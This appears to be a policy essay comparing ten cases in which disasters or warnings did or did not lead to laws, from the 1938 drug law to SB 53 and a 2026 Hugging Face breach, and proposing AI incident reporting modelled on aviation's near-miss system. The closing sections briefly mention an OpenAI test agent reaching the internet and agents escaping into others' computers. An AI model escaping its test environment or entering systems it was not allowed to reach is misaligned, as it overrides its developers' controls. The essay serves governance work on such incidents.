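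*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and found that deepfakes by unknown people led to the strongest demands for legislation. Many incidents involving large technology companies drew few formal responses or none, even though there was a particular company to blame. The sample is biased toward what journalists report, but the finding fits the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the one clear case of Congress passing an AI law.

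*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests a reason. Uber suspended its self-driving tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, but nobody can stop thousands of anonymous people from making deepfakes that way. If that is right, a company that reacts quickly to an incident may make a law seem less necessary. The study's evidence on self-driving cars is thin, though, since it covers 17 events, only three of which were fatal crashes.

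AI developers may have less reason to pause than Uber did. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally. Because the damage cancels out when a company compares racing with waiting, a small disaster changes little unless it leads to something like new liability rules. A company that thinks it is safer than its rival may even speed up. The assumption of equal damage is too strong for a breach like OpenAI's, which brought lawsuits against OpenAI and not its competitors, but it is more reasonable for a catastrophe that would hurt everyone.

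### Ten cases compared

The table measures time from the event or warning that seems to have started the final push for a law. For some cases, another starting date would be just as reasonable.

| Case | Deaths or losses | Identifiable victims | Bill already written | Industry position | President's position | Time to law | Type of law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug law, 1938 | More than 100 deaths | Yes | Yes | Mostly opposed at first | In favor | 8 months | Safety review before sale |
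| Nuclear liability, 1957 | None, but an official estimate of up to 3,400 deaths | No | Yes | In favor | In favor | 6 months after the estimate | Liability cap and insurance |
| Drug law, 1962 | Over 10,000 birth defects, mostly abroad | Yes | Yes | Opposed much of it | In favor | 3 months after front-page US coverage | Proof that drugs work, stricter safety review |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–80 | None | No | No | Scientists opposed the strictest bill | Carter in favor | No law | Research guidelines only |
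| Vaccine injuries, 1986 | Injuries, many disputed | Yes | No | Wanted fewer lawsuits | Signed with reservations | About 4 years | No-fault fund, limits on lawsuits |
| Section 230, 1996 | One company facing a defamation suit | A company | A telecommunications bill it could join | In favor | Signed it | 9 months | Immunity |
| EU duties on general-purpose AI, 2024 | None | No | Yes | Wanted lighter rules | None involved | 18 months after ChatGPT | Testing, reporting and fines |
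| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Sexual humiliation | Yes | No | Mostly in favor | In favor | 19 months after a widely reported school case | Criminal ban, 48-hour removal |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | None | No | No | Fought the stricter first bill | Opposes state AI rules | 19 months after the first bill | Safety plans and incident reports |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | No injuries, total cost unknown | A company | Yes, but still disputed | Divided | Prefers voluntary promises | No federal law after 4½ months | Bills pending |

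### Whether visible victims matter most

The elixir case is the best evidence that visible victims influence legislators more than the size of a risk does. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* counts 71 adults and 34 children among the dead, whom newspaper readers could easily picture. The government's 1957 estimate of deaths from a reactor accident was more than 30 times as high, but those deaths were hypothetical, and Congress responded by protecting the companies.

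All four cases in the table with identifiable human victims led to laws, compared with four of the other six. But the four laws without such victims count against the claim. The median time to a law was 13½ months for both groups, though the comparison is close to meaningless with so few cases and such debatable starting dates. Mass shootings also count against the claim, because they often don't lead to laws even though their victims are highly visible. Victims seem to help most when legislators don't already have fixed positions on what to do.

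### Whether Congress needs a bill ready

Having a bill ready seems to help more. The five laws that grew out of an existing bill took between 3 and 18 months, and the other three took between 19 months and about four years. DeLeo and colleagues give another example, the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

A ready bill can help a law pass faster, but the vaccine law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act and SB 53 are all evidence that legislators don't need one. Having a bill isn't always enough either, since Congress had about a dozen on recombinant DNA and passed none of them.

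A bill should count as "ready" only if the arguments over it are mostly settled, because legislators introduce so many bills that a relevant one will already exist before almost any disaster. As Ballentine points out, the arguments were mostly over in 1937, and that was what mattered. The FRONTIER Act existed in draft before the public knew about the Hugging Face breach, but its sponsors hadn't settled the dispute over state laws and still haven't, so by this standard Congress didn't have a ready bill in July.

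### Whether industry support speeds laws and weakens them

Nuclear companies and internet companies both got laws they liked within nine months. In California, the industry fiercely opposed Wiener's strict bill and the governor vetoed it, while Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53. These cases fit the claim well.

The 1962 drug law is the clearest counterexample. It was strict, and it passed within about three months of the front-page coverage despite drug companies' objections. The TAKE IT DOWN Act counts against the second half of the claim, because large platforms supported it even though it imposes a binding deadline on them. Vaccine makers badly wanted relief but waited about four years for it.

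It is also hard to know whether a company weakened a bill in exchange for its support or supported the bill because someone else had already weakened it. OpenAI publicly asked for mandatory rules in September, but no law has resulted, so one company's support can't have much effect by itself.

A president's support doesn't guarantee a law either, as Carter found. But none of the federal laws in the table passed over a veto, which is a bad sign for any AI bill that Trump opposes.

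### Whether warnings are enough

The claim that warnings alone rarely lead to laws has the weakest support. The EU added its duties for general-purpose models without waiting for a disaster, and legislators passed SB 53 and the nuclear liability cap before anyone was hurt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Governor Newsom convened, argues that governments can act on historical comparisons and simulations as well as observed harm.

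The evidence better supports a narrower claim that warnings rarely persuade Congress to make private companies get permission first. California's SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report information. Congress required companies to show that drugs are safe only after the elixir poisonings. It did require licenses for nuclear reactors in 1954, before any commercial reactor had an accident, but private companies couldn't own reactors until then, so the law gave them something they wanted by relaxing a ban. AI developers are already free to build what they like, and a license requirement would take away some of that freedom.

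### How far ten cases can go

Ten cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, especially since victims, ready bills and presidential support often occur together. Most of the cases are also famous because a law followed. Dinitrophenol, which didn't lead to a law, is much less well known than the elixir. A fair test would list every serious drug accident or AI incident and then count how many led to laws, as Nohrstedt and colleagues did for natural disasters.

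It is also too early to conclude that the Hugging Face breach won't lead to a law. An AI law would come in March 2027 if Congress took as long as it did after the elixir, or in December 2027 if it took as long as it did after the *Exxon Valdez*. Interest may fade before then, but the new Congress could also be more willing to act.

### Near misses

Aviation's most famous system for reporting near misses began after a crash, although the industry is usually cited as one that learns without waiting for crashes. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early after a misunderstanding and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

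In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it so that people don't have to report to the FAA, which could punish them. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others tell NASA about mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

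Even so, some aviation safety rules come only after deadly accidents. Lupo describes international language tests for pilots and controllers, adopted in response to seven accidents between 1976 and 2001 that together killed 1,460 people. Countries had until March 2011 to comply.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The EU's definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a broader definition. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write down why it thinks the model doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakened one of those reasons would count as an incident, which the company would have to report within 24 hours. If OpenAI had relied on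 its test agents being unable to reach the internet, the agent its staff noticed in May would have counted as an incident. But Ortega's plan covers only models already released to the public, so Congress would have to extend it to internal ones.

A company also has to notice the event. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38% of incidents. Engineers and outsiders therefore also need somewhere to send reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends mandatory reports to an independent body as part of a wider system.

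Pilots report near misses because NASA hides their names, but an AI reporting system with the same anonymity would produce poor focusing events, since members of Congress would have no company to question and no victim to invite to a hearing. The FAA can use anonymous reports because it already has the power to change the rules. No federal agency has comparable power over AI, so near-miss reports would help a future regulator more than they would help persuade Congress to create one.

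Congress could get some of both benefits by protecting individual engineers who report promptly while still naming their companies when an agent enters someone else's computers. It could also publish the totals. Members would find it hard to ignore a rise in escapes from 40 in one quarter to 160 in the next, even if nobody had been hurt.
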